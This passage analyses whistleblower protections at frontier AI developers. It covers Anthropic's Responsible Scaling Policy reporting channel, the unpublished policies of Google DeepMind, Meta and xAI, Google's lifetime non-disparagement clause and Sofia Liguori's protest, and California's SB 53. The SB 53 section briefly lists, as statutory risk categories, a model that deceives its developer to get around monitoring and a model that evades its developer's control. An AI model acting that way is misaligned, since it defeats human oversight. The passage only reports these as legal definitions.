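The Responsible Scaling Officer receives complaints. Under the RSP, the officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and gives final approval to each Risk Report together with the chief executive. If the engineer reports that Anthropic relied on an inadequate Risk Report to release a model, the default investigator is one of the two people who approved that report.

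One argument for this arrangement is that the officer knows the rules and the models, and has the authority to fix a problem at once. A compliance lawyer might take weeks to understand a complaint about how a team tested a model. Most breaches are also probably minor and accidental, so it makes sense to report them to the person who can correct them.

In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy, left basic techniques out of other tests, and not designed one set of tests to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering this, but it also judged for itself that every case posed minimal risk, attributed the replacement of tests to an ambiguity in the policy,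 and extended the testing interval from three months to six. An officer who administers the policy can excuse a breach by interpreting the policy generously, or can change the policy, with the board's approval, so that the same conduct no longer counts as a breach.

The right to name another leader helps only if that person is independent. Every executive works under the chief executive, who shares the final decision on Risk Reports. The RSP guarantees that a board member will receive reports about the officer, but it does not guarantee this for reports about the chief executive.

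The board member who receives complaints about the officer may also be a company executive. AIWI reports that under the December 2025 version, complaints about the officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This satisfied the RSP because she sat on the board, but she is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The February wording allows the same arrangement because it requires only a board member, not a director from outside management. An employee might reasonably doubt that the president would investigate a decision her brother and a fellow co-founder had made together.

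The quarterly updates to the board are the best safeguard against a complaint being suppressed, since directors should hear of every report. How much they learn depends on who writes the updates, which the RSP no longer specifies. If the Responsible Scaling Officer writes them, the board may read only that an employee misunderstood the policy. A director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could instead receive the original reports, at least those about the officer or the chief executive.

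### No published figures

There is no known public count of the people who have used the channel, or of reports, findings or complaints of retaliation. In the May 2025 version of its RSP, Anthropic promised periodic information on internal reports. AIWI writes that the company informally shared some information about usage during a review by METR, but gives no numbers. The four shortfalls of 2024 don't show how often employees used the channel, because Anthropic attributed their discovery to its own review and not to employees' reports.

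AIWI nonetheless welcomed the policy. It called Anthropic the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system, citing a promise to "measure and verify compliance to this policy through various methods". It also credited the company with publishing the policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is mostly fair, though California's frontier AI law, which includes whistleblower protections, was due to take effect two weeks later. Outsiders would learn little from the monitoring unless Anthropic published the results, and two months after AIWI's praise the company removed its only commitment to publish them, which was in the RSP.

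Anthropic is not known to have changed its reporting policy since February 2026 or to have issued a new version of the RSP since July's. Its securities filings and stock market listing that autumn therefore do not appear to have led it to revise either document.

### Whether the law protects an RSP report

Anthropic's reporting policy describes internal reports about RSP breaches as "protected by law". This may reassure employees, but it is doubtful that the law protects every such report. AIWI noted that the statement could rest on several legal bases and wanted Anthropic to specify which.

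The RSP is voluntary. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* distinguishes it from the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for complying with California's law and other regulations. Breaching the RSP is usually not illegal, though breaching the compliance framework may be. An employee who reports that Anthropic published a Risk Report a week late, for example, has described a breach of the RSP but probably no crime, public danger or regulatory violation. It is hard to see which statute would forbid Anthropic from punishing her for the report.

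A statute might well protect a more serious report, but only because of the facts in the report, since a company cannot extend a statute's coverage by announcing that it applies.

The phrase could still help an employee in court. If she reported a breach because Anthropic had assured her that the law protected her, her report would be a good example of the reliance that promissory estoppel requires. Anthropic might answer that it had only described the law and promised nothing beyond it. Anthropic could settle the matter by naming the statutes it means and accepting the same duties by contract where none of them applies.

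### Earned benefits and equity

Anthropic's definition of retaliation includes "hindering any earned benefits", which resembles the 2024 open letter's demand that companies not hinder "any vested economic benefit". Anthropic's wording comes closer to protecting equity than anything in OpenAI's policy, though it does not mention shares.

On a broad reading, vested shares are an earned benefit, because an employee receives them for work already done. Cancelling them or stopping her from selling them would then be retaliation. On a narrower reading, "benefits" has its usual employment meaning, such as health insurance, paid leave and pension contributions, as distinct from pay and equity. The verb favours the employee, since a company can hinder a benefit without taking it away. McCandlish's statement that Anthropic never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity shows the company's past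 practice, but does not settle what "benefits" means in a later policy.

Neither reading easily covers unvested shares, which the employee has not yet earned. If Anthropic dismissed her for making a report, the dismissal would be retaliation, but the loss of shares that would have vested the next year might not count as a separate wrong requiring compensation. The survey answers also give little reason to expect compensation under the general policy. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies specify remedies for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. Anthropic did not select that option, and neither did OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

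## The unpublished policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI all promise some protection to staff who raise concerns, but AIWI reported that as of January 2026 none of the three had published a full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders have to infer the rules from codes of conduct, survey answers and press reports. The most detailed answers from Google and xAI date from November 2025. Google reported no changes in 2026, and xAI did not return the survey that year.

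### Google's code of conduct and survey answers

Google's code of conduct applies to staff at Google DeepMind, its AI division. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code sets out how to raise a concern and what staff can report. It has a no-retaliation clause that protects employees and the extended workforce. Google also has several unpublished internal policies on whistleblowing.

Google DeepMind's answers to the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 describe internal rules that are in several ways better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's published ones. Staff could report a credible safety concern even if nobody had broken a specific policy. They could also report pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. Google promised to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it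 missed a deadline, the whistleblower could take the report to the board or leadership, and to regulators or other outsiders. OpenAI sets no deadlines for safety concerns, and Anthropic sets none for finishing an investigation into a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The answers on independence were also strong. Google's whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers without anyone's approval, and had their own AI experts and a budget to hire others. Employees could bypass their managers and report to a board member or an independent third party. Protection against retaliation extended to former employees, contractors, research partners and people who help a whistleblower, although former employees and contractors had fewer reporting channels.

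Google claimed less in two areas. It said it offers technical protection to people who report anonymously, but did not choose the survey option that also promised confidentiality to people who give their names. It also did not say that its policy specifies remedies for retaliation, such as reinstatement or compensation.

If the internal policies match these answers, an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe would be better placed at Google than at most of its competitors. But because the answers were chosen from a list, she would need to see the policy's wording to know how Google defines a credible concern and who decides whether hers is one.

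### Meta's code and integrity line

Less is public about Meta's policies. Its code of conduct prohibits retaliation and explains how staff can raise concerns and how the company investigates them. It also refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the Future of Life Institute found no link to that document and could not retrieve it. Meta employees may well be able to read it on an internal site, but a contractor deciding whether to report, or a lawyer advising a former employee, may not have access.

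Meta does publish the address of its integrity line, a web page for submitting reports that runs on the same outside platform as OpenAI's Integrity Line. An outside platform can make it harder for the company to trace a report, but it does not determine who at Meta reads the report or whether that person works for the executive the report is about.

Meta also publishes its harassment policy, so it is evidently willing to let outsiders read some of its rules on complaints. That makes it harder to see why it should keep its whistleblower policy private.

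### xAI's two sets of answers

xAI, which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, has a safety framework that it calls its Risk Management Framework. It has also stated that employees have "whistleblower protections" when they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". This is a narrow promise. An employee who finds that xAI has weakened its safety tests may have discovered a serious problem without being able to show that anyone is in imminent danger.

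Most of what is known about xAI's internal rules comes from two Future of Life Institute surveys taken four months apart. The answers differ so much that neither set is reliable.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an investigation | Management must approve | No approval needed, even to investigate senior management |
| What staff can report | Lawbreaking, credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns, misleading statements | Lawbreaking |
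| Anonymous reports | Not accepted | Accepted, without specified technical protection |
| Protected reports to outsiders | In cases of imminent serious harm or a reasonable fear of physical harm | To a competent regulator |
| Forms of retaliation named | Dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, blacklisting, legal action | None |
| Deadlines | None | None |

The change on investigations would be a major improvement if it is real, because under the July rules a manager could have blocked an inquiry into their own decision. But over the same period, the concerns that staff could report narrowed to lawbreaking, so under the November answers the policy would not explicitly cover the engineer's report about a dangerous but legal model. xAI may have rewritten its policy between the surveys, or two people may have filled in the form differently.

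In July xAI also said that its policy protected only current employees, and that nothing in its agreements could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Nobody outside the company can check either answer, and it is unclear whether the policy still applies now that xAI is part of SpaceX. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, so xAI's staff should at least have a published code of conduct, which the main US exchanges require.

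Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all publicly traded, so their former staff do not need tender offers to sell vested shares. In its survey answers, Google counted cuts to pay or benefits as retaliation. xAI did so in July but not in November.

### The reasons for not publishing

The three companies have given very little explanation for keeping their whistleblowing policies private. When the Future of Life Institute asked Google about its policy, Google chose the option for companies with a public policy and linked to its code of conduct. The institute did not count the code as a whistleblowing policy, and recorded that Google had not published one or explained why.

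xAI's whole explanation in July 2025 was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". Most whistleblowing policies apply mainly to a company's own workers, and OpenAI published one anyway. People considering a job at xAI also have an interest in the rules that would protect them. In November xAI left the explanation blank, and Meta had given no public reason at all.

### What a code of conduct can do about a lawful danger

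A general code of conduct gives an employee somewhere to report a concern and a promise to cite if her manager retaliates. This may be enough for a report of fraud or harassment, which the law and the code both forbid. It is much less useful to someone who believes a model is dangerous even though nobody has broken a rule.

Codes tend to protect reports of violations. Alibaba's, for example, covers breaches of the law, the code and related company policies. Under a code like that, the engineer has to connect her concern to a particular rule. She can report a breach of company policy if her team skipped a test that the company's safety framework requires. But if the team ran every test and she thinks the tests were too easy, that is only a professional disagreement, and the code may not protect her for pressing it. A code that also covers salespeople and accountants is unlikely to specify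 who is competent to judge such a dispute.

A company can also narrow what counts as a violation by changing its own rules. Google's AI principles used to exclude work on weapons and surveillance, but Google removed those commitments in 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Before then, an employee who learned of a weapons project could have reported it as a breach of the principles. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 Google signed a contract letting the US Department of War use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. An employee who thinks this is dangerous would now struggle to identify a Google rule that the contract breaks.

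In *why i left google deepmind*, a researcher describes trying to change the terms of the deal before Google signed it. The researcher drafted a counteroffer, which experts in military and surveillance law praised, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, by the researcher's account, let it "wilt unattended" until Google agreed to a contract without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI. The researcher then resigned.

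This is only the researcher's account, and a company does not have to accept every proposal its staff make. But the researcher saw no action on the proposal even though it had reached the chief executive, further than most internal reports get. A deadline for a reasoned reply would have helped more than a promise not to retaliate. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it sets such deadlines for whistleblowing reports, but it is unclear whether an objection to a lawful military contract would count as whistleblowing.

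### The lifetime clause in UK contracts

Some employment contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain contain a non-disparagement clause that bars employees from publicly criticising Google, even after they leave. The Washington Post reported on the clause on 3 November 2026, after examining a contract and interviewing two current employees. The ban in that contract had no end date, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web, which summarised the report in *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). The number of employees who have signed such a contract is not public.

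OpenAI's 2024 agreements imposed a similar lifelong silence, but OpenAI presented them to departing employees and threatened their vested equity. Many Google DeepMind employees accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). They worried about being sued, and press accounts describe no threat to their shares.

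### Sofia Liguori's decision to speak

The clause attracted attention because Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, broke it. She joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Google's military work, especially the Pentagon contract and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. Google has said its work with Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

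Liguori spent about eight months trying to change the company from inside. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that news articles she posted in internal channels were taken down if they contained the word "genocide", under a rule against "aggressive language". She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the Pentagon deal.

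A Google DeepMind engineer stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She resigned on 20 October 2026 with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

She then gave interviews to several news organisations. According to Radar Digital, she told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to ignore the restriction. She had long accepted that Google, whose parent company Alphabet was worth about $3.5 trillion, might fire her for her activism, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

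The published accounts of her case mention letters, meetings and a petition, but no report to an ethics officer or a hotline, so the case does not test the formal procedures that Google described to the Future of Life Institute. Her objections concerned contracts that Google had openly signed, so the main obstacle was the non-disparagement clause rather than her duty of confidentiality.

### The internal protest and Google's reply

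Liguori's interviews led other UK employees to check their own contracts, where they found similar clauses. Dozens discussed the clauses on Google's internal messaging platform. Some criticised them openly, and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

The two employees who spoke to The Washington Post said the clause made it harder to tell the public about the possible consequences of AI. Both asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). One argued that the public "deserves to know" about the technology, and that people often learned of its harms only because staff spoke out.

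In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson confirmed that Google had recently changed its contracts for new employees so that the ban no longer extends beyond their employment. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," the spokesperson said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

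The protesters also wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts. Google had not done so by 5 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). A researcher hired under the new terms is therefore free to criticise Google after leaving, while a colleague hired earlier for the same job has to rely on the company's assurance.

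Neither change helps current employees much. The assurance covers former staff, and the new contracts remove only the part of the ban that applied after employment. A current employee who publicly criticises a model launch could apparently still be in breach of contract, regardless of when she joined. Many employers restrict what their staff say in public, and Google has a reasonable interest in settling disagreements internally first. But current employees are the most likely to know about a danger while there is still time to prevent it.

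### How an unenforced clause can keep people silent

Google's assurance makes a lawsuit against Liguori or anyone in her position much less likely, and going back on it would embarrass the company. Employees still had good reasons to want the clause deleted.

Like the weaker of OpenAI's emails to former staff in 2024, the assurance leaves the company free to change its mind. The clause lasts for life, and future executives might feel less bound by what their predecessors told the UK office. Reports also differ on the assurance's wording. Breese reports that Google "will not" enforce the clause, which is a promise about the future, while Radar Digital reports that Google "does not" apply it to former employees, which may only describe past practice.

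The clause can also deter people who doubt that Google would enforce it or win if it tried. Defending even a weak lawsuit takes money and time, and Google has far more of both than an engineer does. UK law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says, but it does not protect all criticism. A researcher who wants to call a safety test inadequate may have to pay a lawyer to learn whether the law covers her, which gives her a reason to say nothing.

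An assurance also helps only people who know about it and believe it. The executive was speaking to UK staff, and people who left years ago may not have heard about it. Press accounts do not mention Google sending individual letters like the emails OpenAI sent.

One employee told The Washington Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be unfair to Google, because companies often reuse old contract terms without reconsidering them, but the effect on a cautious employee is much the same either way.

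Liguori thinks staff overestimate the danger. In an interview recorded before Google gave its assurance, she told Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries". No lawsuit has been reported so far, which supports her view. But her colleagues could not know where the real boundaries were until somebody risked crossing the written ones.

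It is hard to see what legitimate purpose a lifelong ban on criticism serves, particularly now that Google has decided not to impose one on new employees. There is a case for some limits on what former staff say. As Spider's Web points out, criticising an employer does not make someone an impartial judge, and an employee may misjudge a risk or lack the full context. But Google could answer a mistaken critic in public without the ban, and its confidentiality terms would still protect its secrets.

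### The clause and Google's survey answers

Google DeepMind had acknowledged restrictions of this kind a year before the dispute. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether any of their agreements contained clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns. Google said it had such clauses, but that they limited only public disclosure and left people free to speak internally or to regulators.

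Google could instead have answered that it had a written policy never to enforce the clauses against safety disclosures, but it did not. Each company could pick only one answer, so Google may still have had such a policy. Its choice is nevertheless a reason to ask whether the assurance of November 2026 exists in writing.

Two of Google's other answers are hard to reconcile with the contracts. Google said its whistleblowing policy fully protected people who went to accredited journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels had failed. It also said it counted legal action against a whistleblower as forbidden retaliation. If both answers are accurate, an employee who reports a danger internally, gets no adequate response and then tells a newspaper should be safe from a lawsuit, even though she signed a contract that forbids her to criticise the company.

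The policy and the contract clause conflict, so one must override the other. Google may intend the policy to override the clause for genuine whistleblowing, and the clause to remain in force for other criticism. That would be defensible, but employees would need to know what counts as whistleblowing, and Google has not published the document that would define it. The near-perfect marks the institute gave Google on these two subjects in July 2026 therefore deserve less confidence than they seemed to at the time.

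Employees may soon have another way to press for changes to their contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that about 1,200 Google DeepMind staff in London were due to vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. The organisers' main demand was a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that would let armed forces automate killing.

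## California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It gives some employees of frontier developers in the state a right they can enforce in court when they report a danger, so they no longer depend only on company promises. Employees whose job is to manage severe AI risks are protected when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law. The Act does not protect disclosures to the press.

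### The developers it binds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must set up an anonymous reporting process.

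Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot be sure which meet the definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is now out of date. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law, so it evidently considers itself bound. xAI probably became a large developer when it joined SpaceX, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

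### Covered employees

The Act's strongest protection is for a covered employee, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or damage to property. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves.
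- A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

An employee is covered only if her job includes dealing with the risk of one of these incidents, though she does not have to witness one. An engineer who tests whether models can help with biological weapons clearly qualifies, and a salesperson almost certainly does not, but many jobs fall between the two. The Institute for Law & AI says that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading might cover only the part of a safety team that works on catastrophic risk.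 The institute expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court may have to decide.

An employee who is unsure whether the Act covers her can check whether her company has told her about her rights under it. Every frontier developer must notify its covered employees, either by displaying a notice at work at all times or by sending each of them a written notice every year and ensuring they acknowledge it. A developer that displays the notice must also give equivalent notice to new staff and, periodically, to remote workers. A notice addressed to her would be useful evidence that the company considered her covered, though its absence would not prove the opposite.

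Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often hire them to evaluate models and look for ways around their safeguards. The institute suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee. The definition does not mention former employees either.

### Recipients and reasonable cause

A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can go to any of them first. The Act does not define "federal authority", and both the institute and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubt whether the term includes members of Congress. Journalists and private evaluators are not on the list, even when the danger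 is imminent.

To be protected, a whistleblower must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the Act's rules. A whistleblower who turns out to be mistaken is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

A covered employee can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the lack of a confidentiality rule for reports to the state, but older law partly provides one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 legislative analysis, *SB 53*, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

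A protected report may still achieve little. The institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Partly because of this problem, the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for employees to be able to go to the public.

### The threshold for catastrophic risk

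A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
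2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an engineer who tests for biological risks finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a contagious virus, in far more detail than any public source. She also finds that the safeguard meant to block such answers often fails, and her company plans to release the model next week. A single release of the virus could kill more than 50 people, and the model would be giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, so her concern meets the threshold. The model's planned release makes the danger specific, and she can report it to the Attorney General before anyone is hurt.

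Suppose instead that she finds that the company's medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a common drug, and she estimates that it will kill 200 patients over the next year. That is four times the number in the definition, but the patients would die in separate incidents, and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of behaviour. The Act would therefore not protect her report as a warning of catastrophic risk. She would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law.

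The three kinds of behaviour do not cover some large risks. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack does not count if a human directs the model, however much damage it does. The Act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An engineer who fears that a lawful military use of her company's model could kill civilians therefore could not rely on this protection. Luskin compares this to the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful federal activity but caused deaths and serious illness.

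A whistleblower needs only reasonable cause, not proof of how much harm a safety risk would cause. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft of the bill, overstated this burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove the extent of the harm. But the size of a rare accident is hard to estimate, and a researcher who thinks 20 or 200 people might die cannot easily tell whether the law protects her.

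### Breaches of a published safety framework

The right to report violations of the Act may be more useful in practice. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

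These duties make many violations of company policy violations of state law as well. For example, a company now breaks the law if it releases a model before finishing the tests its published framework requires. An engineer who reports this does not have to show that the release could have caused deaths.

The developer still writes its own framework. The Act lists the subjects the framework must address but does not set a level of safety, and the developer can weaken a rule if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. An employee also has to check which document contains the rule. A breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, violates the Act only if Anthropic's separate compliance framework has the same requirement or the company has made a misleading statement about it.

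### The internal process at large developers

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer need not share it with that person.

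The Act requires monthly updates to anonymous reporters and quarterly reports to directors, which goes beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in public. To update an anonymous reporter, a company needs a system that the reporter can return to without revealing their name. Monthly updates also make it harder for a company to forget a report, and the quarterly reports inform directors of it even if the company's investigators reject it. AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy did not expressly commit to either, but the Act requires the company to provide both.

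The process is not fully independent. The Act does not define "reasonable", and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a company might let its own lawyers, or an executive whom a report could accuse, run the channel. The Act also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. Even with the exception for accused executives, a report about the chief executive can go to officers whose jobs depend on the chief executive.

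The standard of belief also differs. An employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she sincerely reports a danger that a court later considers far-fetched, and her manager identifies and dismisses her, she may have no claim under the Act even though she used the channel as the law intended.

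### Remedies and the burden of proof

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. It does not have to be the main reason. If she succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never made the report.

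Suppose the engineer reports a missing test, and two weeks later her manager dismisses her for poor performance. If her earlier reviews were good, the timing may be enough to persuade a court that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as warnings from before the report. Showing that the manager had some complaints about her work would not be enough.

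A covered employee who sues can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. An order that keeps her in her job could matter a great deal if she has unvested shares, because they may continue to vest.

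The financial consequences for the company are less certain. A court may order it to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. However, Luskin notes that the Act does not specify back pay or damages and still allows arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Employees can combine the Act's remedies with those under other California laws. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The $1 million penalty applies to breaches of the safety and transparency rules, not to retaliation.

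The Act does not directly protect a whistleblower's equity. It does not mention vesting, tender offers or compensation for forfeited shares, although a court could well find that a company retaliated if it cancelled her shares because of a protected report.

Under one clause, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage or loss. This appears to mean only that a fall in a company's share price cannot count towards the $1 billion threshold, because the whistleblower chapter refers to property only when it defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press instead took the clause to limit what a whistleblower could sue to recover.

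The Act also prohibits a frontier developer from entering into or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. An exit agreement that barred the employee from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger would be unlawful, but this provision does not prohibit a general ban on criticising the company in public.

### How the protection narrowed

Whistleblower protection was central to the bill from the start. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an April analysis, describes a proposal to protect people who reported "critical risks" and to plan a public computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, the year before. After an expert group appointed by Newsom published its report in June 2025, SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the rules on safety frameworks and incident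 reports.

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the bill still protected every employee of a large developer. Legislators changed this in early September, shortly before the final votes.

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can report a danger | All employees | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
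| Outside firms that help assess risk | Developers may not stop them from reporting | No protection |
| Danger they can report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events that count | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model carries out or assists an attack | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |

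Lowering the required number of deaths broadened the law, but every other change in the table narrowed it. Under the July version, the medical chatbot's 200 deaths might have counted as one "course of conduct", although bad medical advice would still not have been on the list of dangerous capabilities.

It is not clear who asked for the changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved. The newspaper found that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic, which supported the bill, had provided "technical assistance".

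TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group argued that the state should not rewrite whistleblower law for one industry. They preferred existing law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, because it gives a clearer standard. They wrote that people in AI research may disagree significantly about which actions create a risk. The point about clarity is fair, and critics of the Act also complain that its definition of catastrophic risk is hard to apply. But existing law alone would not have protected an employee who reported a serious danger that was still legal.

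### Whether the protection is an illusion

Critics told the Public Press that the law appears to protect whistleblowers but shields companies from many of them. The newspaper compared it with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which cover any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even if no one has broken the law. These older laws also undermine Wiener's description of SB 53 as the first law he knew of to protect reports of unsafe but lawful practices. The Signals Network, a non-profit that represents technology whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the narrower definition of who qualifies "concerning".

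Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version by arguing that protecting too many people might lead to more abuse. He also said the sponsors took seriously companies' fears about trade secrets and about being dragged into disputes by whistleblowers. Those fears are a weak reason to narrow SB 53, which never gave anyone a right to publish confidential documents. Reports go to managers, colleagues or government officials, the public cannot obtain them under the records law, and state officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing them on. Letting a model trainer or an outside tester use the same channels would have added little risk of a public leak.

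The Act protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk before it leads to harm, or who reports a missing safety test or a misleading statement even if nobody is ever hurt. The critics are mistaken on this point. The newspaper reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees have protection only after an incident has caused injury or death. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the Act uses that term to define which employees are covered, not what they can report.

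SB 53 therefore protects whistleblowers unevenly. Protection is strong for a safety researcher who tells the state about a broken commitment, but weaker for one who reports a danger that breaks no law and whose size is uncertain. Many other people who might notice a catastrophic danger, including outside testers, have no protection unless another law provides it.

### California's general whistleblower law

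Other employees can rely on Labor Code section 1102.5, which applies to every industry in California. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to another employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the section covers reports of SB 53 violations.

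Under California's older whistleblower law, a product manager who learns that her company has broken its published safety framework can tell the Attorney General, even though managing catastrophic risk is not part of her job. SB 53 expressly preserves this right. The Act also made many safety commitments legally binding, which gave employees outside its definition of a covered employee more violations to report under the older law.

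Section 1102.5 also protects employees whom the company wrongly suspects of making a report, or thinks might make one. It applies even if reporting problems is part of their job. This matters for safety staff, because a company could otherwise argue that they were only doing their normal work. The Institute for Law & AI believes that any employee who used a company's anonymous channel to report a violation would be protected, though the company might not give all employees access to it.

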